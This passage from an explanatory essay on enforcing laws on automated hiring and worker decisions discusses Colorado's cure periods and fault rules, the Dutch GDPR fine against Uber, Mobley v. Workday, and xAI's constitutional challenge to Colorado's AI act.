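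Colorado's law is stricter. It requires the attorney general to send a notice of violation only if a cure seems possible, and lets the attorney general sue if the company has not cured the breach after 60 days. The attorney general need not offer a cure period after demonstrating that the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. An employer that deliberately waits for a notice before complying is breaking the law knowingly, but it may leave no written evidence of that decision.

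The table applies such an exception to the New York figures, along with two other changes:

| Assumption | Chance of detection needed for compliance to pay |
|---|---|
| Full fine, no cure period | 5.3% |
| The city imposes a tenth of the maximum fine | 53% |
| Publishing a poor audit would add $50,000 in expected legal costs | 19% |
| Cure period, but the regulator can prove knowledge in one case in four | 21% |
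| Cure period, and the regulator can prove knowledge in one case in 20 | Even certain detection is not enough |

The calculation leaves out bad publicity, private lawsuits and the many managers who obey a law because it is the law. It also treats each year separately, although a second breach could count as a repeated one and no longer qualify for the cure period.

### The case for cure periods

Companies covered by Colorado's law have good reasons to want leniency. The attorney general adopted the final rules six weeks before they take effect, and terms such as "non-de minimis factor" leave room for honest mistakes. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups objected to the tight timetable. The attorney general's department had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw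 pointed out that the statement does not bind later decisions. The Chamber of Commerce wanted at least twelve months after the rules were published before the first duties began.

A cure can also serve affected people better than a fine. If an employer's letters omit the link for requesting human review, applicants benefit more from a corrected letter within 60 days than from a penalty paid to the state three years later. Sending a notice is also much cheaper than going to court, so a department with few staff could deal with more companies.

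However, a corrected letter helps only future applicants unless the employer also writes to those it has already rejected. The act does not define what a cure must include. Because the attorney general decides whether a cure is possible, they could insist that the employer reopen the affected decisions as part of it. This would help the people already harmed and make it more expensive for employers to wait for a notice before complying.

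Crenshaw asked instead for a rule that "knowing" and "repeated" violations mean systemic or uncorrected non-compliance, not isolated errors. Exempting isolated errors is reasonable. But if "uncorrected" meant that a company could knowingly ignore a duty and then correct the breach after receiving a notice, the employer in the calculation would risk no penalty.

The cure provision expires on 1 January 2030. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the department brought, how many cure periods it offered and how many of those periods ended without the company fixing the violation. These figures should help legislators decide whether to renew the provision, although they will exclude companies that never complied and never received a notice.

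### Uber's €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained to the national data protection authority through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, while *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) gives 2020 to 2022.

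Uber's software temporarily closed the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, so they could not earn money through Uber. Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions*, gives the examples of drivers who seemed to take unnecessary detours to raise the fare and drivers who accepted trips they did not appear to intend to complete. The authority found that the software also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low.

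The authority concluded that Uber had broken the GDPR's rule against significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and had told drivers too little about those decisions. Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed. It said fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also said its current policies include human review and let drivers contest a suspension. According to the European Data Protection Board, Uber has stopped the violations, and no court has given a final judgment.

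The fine shows that GDPR penalties can be severe. It is the second largest under the regulation, after Meta's €1.2 billion in 2023, and is roughly 2% of Uber's annual revenue, about half the maximum. Even a 1% chance of such a fine is an expected cost of €8.25 million, enough to pay 165 human reviewers €50,000 each for a year. The case also shows the value of collective complaints. A single driver might assume a suspension was a mistake, but 171 drivers with similar stories gave the authorities a reason to examine the system.

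However, the decision came more than three and a half years after the conduct ended, and the appeal will add to the delay. Uber is also still appealing a €290 million fine from 2024, which arose from the same complaints and concerned transfers of drivers' data to the United States. Delay also weakens the deterrent, because a company that can earn 8% a year on its money needs to set aside only about €606 million today to pay €825 million in four years.

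None of the fine goes to the drivers. Those who lost income would have to claim compensation separately, and would need evidence of what they could have earned several years ago.

### Suing the supplier

Private lawsuits can compensate the people harmed, and they do not depend on a regulator's budget. The leading American case about hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in a federal court in California in 2023. Workday supplies recruitment software to many large employers. Derek Mobley claims that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

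Federal discrimination law mainly covers employers and employment agencies, and Workday had not employed Mobley or found jobs for him. His lawyers therefore relied on a provision that extends the definition of an employer to its agents. They argued that if an employer delegates the task of rejecting applicants to an outside company, that company acts as the employer's agent and can itself be liable.

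In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed this theory to proceed but rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. She distinguished Workday's software, as Mobley described it, from a tool like a spreadsheet that only applies an employer's criteria. Mobley said the software recommended some applicants and rejected others, and that one rejection had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. At that stage she had to assume his allegations were true. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period.

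In the latest reported ruling, in June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the claims include disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law. Workday had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge found this "odd" for a company based in California, since the argument would expose it to the laws of every other state. The ruling does not decide whether the software discriminated.

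Workday's main defence is that its customers, not Workday, decide whom to hire. This has some force, because a supplier does not control every setting. In the monitoring example, a manager's stricter cut-off nearly halved women's impact ratio without changing the scores, and it would be unfair to hold the supplier liable for that. But if suppliers could never be liable, someone rejected by 100 employers that used the same faulty model would have to sue each employer separately, and the supplier, which is best able to repair the model, would have less reason to do so.

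Business groups generally prefer enforcement by a regulator, because private suits can punish trivial errors, such as a late notice, and push companies into settling weak claims. Under Colorado's law, only the attorney general can enforce the requirements for notices, explanations and human review, but people can still sue for discrimination under existing law. A rejected applicant who never received an explanation can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue over the missing explanation, and without it she may lack the evidence to sue for discrimination.

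### How Colorado divides fault

Colorado's new law directly addresses the question in the Workday case. In a suit under the state's anti-discrimination laws, either the developer or the deployer may be liable if an automated system materially influenced the decision, and the court decides how much each is at fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract.

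Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the developer 40% at fault, because its model marked down seasonal work, and the employer 60% at fault, because it chose an extreme cut-off and ignored warnings in the developer's instructions. The developer would owe $40,000 and the employer $60,000. If the developer is bankrupt, the applicant may collect only $60,000. Under joint and several liability, she could recover the full $100,000 from the employer, which would then have to seek the developer's share from the developer. The act does not create joint and several liability, but preserves it where existing law allows it.

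Dividing liability according to fault gives each company a reason to correct the part it controls. It also complicates cases, because the court needs the developer's test results and the employer's settings, and each company has a reason to blame the other. The employer that adapted a general-purpose language model to score applicants would probably be held entirely at fault under these rules, since the model's maker never offered it for hiring.

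The act also voids contract clauses that protect a developer or deployer from liability for its own discrimination, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Without this rule, a large vendor could require every small customer to cover its losses. A developer can still rely on such a clause if the customer used the system for an unintended purpose and the developer had supplied the required documentation. Developers and deployers may both buy insurance.

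The Colorado act's exemption for health-care organisations does not apply to the section on fault, so these organisations can still be liable under that section. Complying with the act is not a defence to a discrimination claim.

### Challenges to the laws themselves

A company can also ask a court to strike down the duty. On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general over the state's 2024 act, which required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. In its complaint, xAI (2026) accused the state of using the law to force its own opinions on controversial topics into AI systems.

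The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that deployers who had to watch for unequal results would adjust their systems by race or sex to equalize those results, which would itself be discrimination. It also objected that the act exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs.

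By mid-November Colorado had filed no defence on the merits, but there are answers to these arguments. Since the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, American employers could be held liable for unjustified gaps between groups. An employer can respond to a gap by dropping an irrelevant criterion, such as unbroken employment, without treating anyone differently by race. The speech claim is also weaker for a credit score than for a chatbot's answer about politics. The diversity exemption was more vulnerable, because it allowed some companies to deliberately treat people differently by race or sex.

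The replacement act contains neither that exemption nor the duty of care, so xAI will have to change its case if it wants to continue. It could argue that the new notices and explanations are compelled speech, but US courts usually allow states to require companies to disclose plain facts about their services.

The lawsuit has already weakened Colorado's enforcement. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved a pause the parties had requested. Under it, the attorney general may not investigate or penalise violations of the 2024 act, or of any law that replaced it that session, if they occur before the 15th day after the court rules on an injunction request from xAI. The order's wording is not limited to violations by xAI. The company has 28 days from the adoption of final rules to make its request, so the deadline is about 17 December. The docket showed no request by mid-November.

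The new duties will therefore begin on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general cannot yet enforce them. If the court ruled on 1 March, an employer that sent no explanations in January or February would face no state penalty for those breaches, even if it knowingly broke the law.

The federal government is also trying to displace state AI laws more generally. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge such laws in court, and a framework for national legislation published in March 2026. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reports that in July the administration issued a proposal aimed at state AI laws and named Colorado's 2024 act in it, although the state had already repealed the act.

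An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law. Congress can override state laws by statute, but attempts to do so had failed as of spring 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Justice Department's support does not guarantee success in court. It also backed xAI against a Minnesota ban on software that creates fake nude images, but a judge refused an injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue. xAI has appealed.

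Supporters of a single federal standard reasonably object to the cost of complying with different state laws. The hiring tool in the earlier example was subject to different tests in New York, Colorado and California, and an employer that recruits nationally has to satisfy all of them. But no federal law gives job applicants a general right to an explanation or human review of an automated decision. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating such a right, a rejected applicant in Denver could still sue for discrimination under federal law, but the employer would no longer have to tell her that software had scored her.
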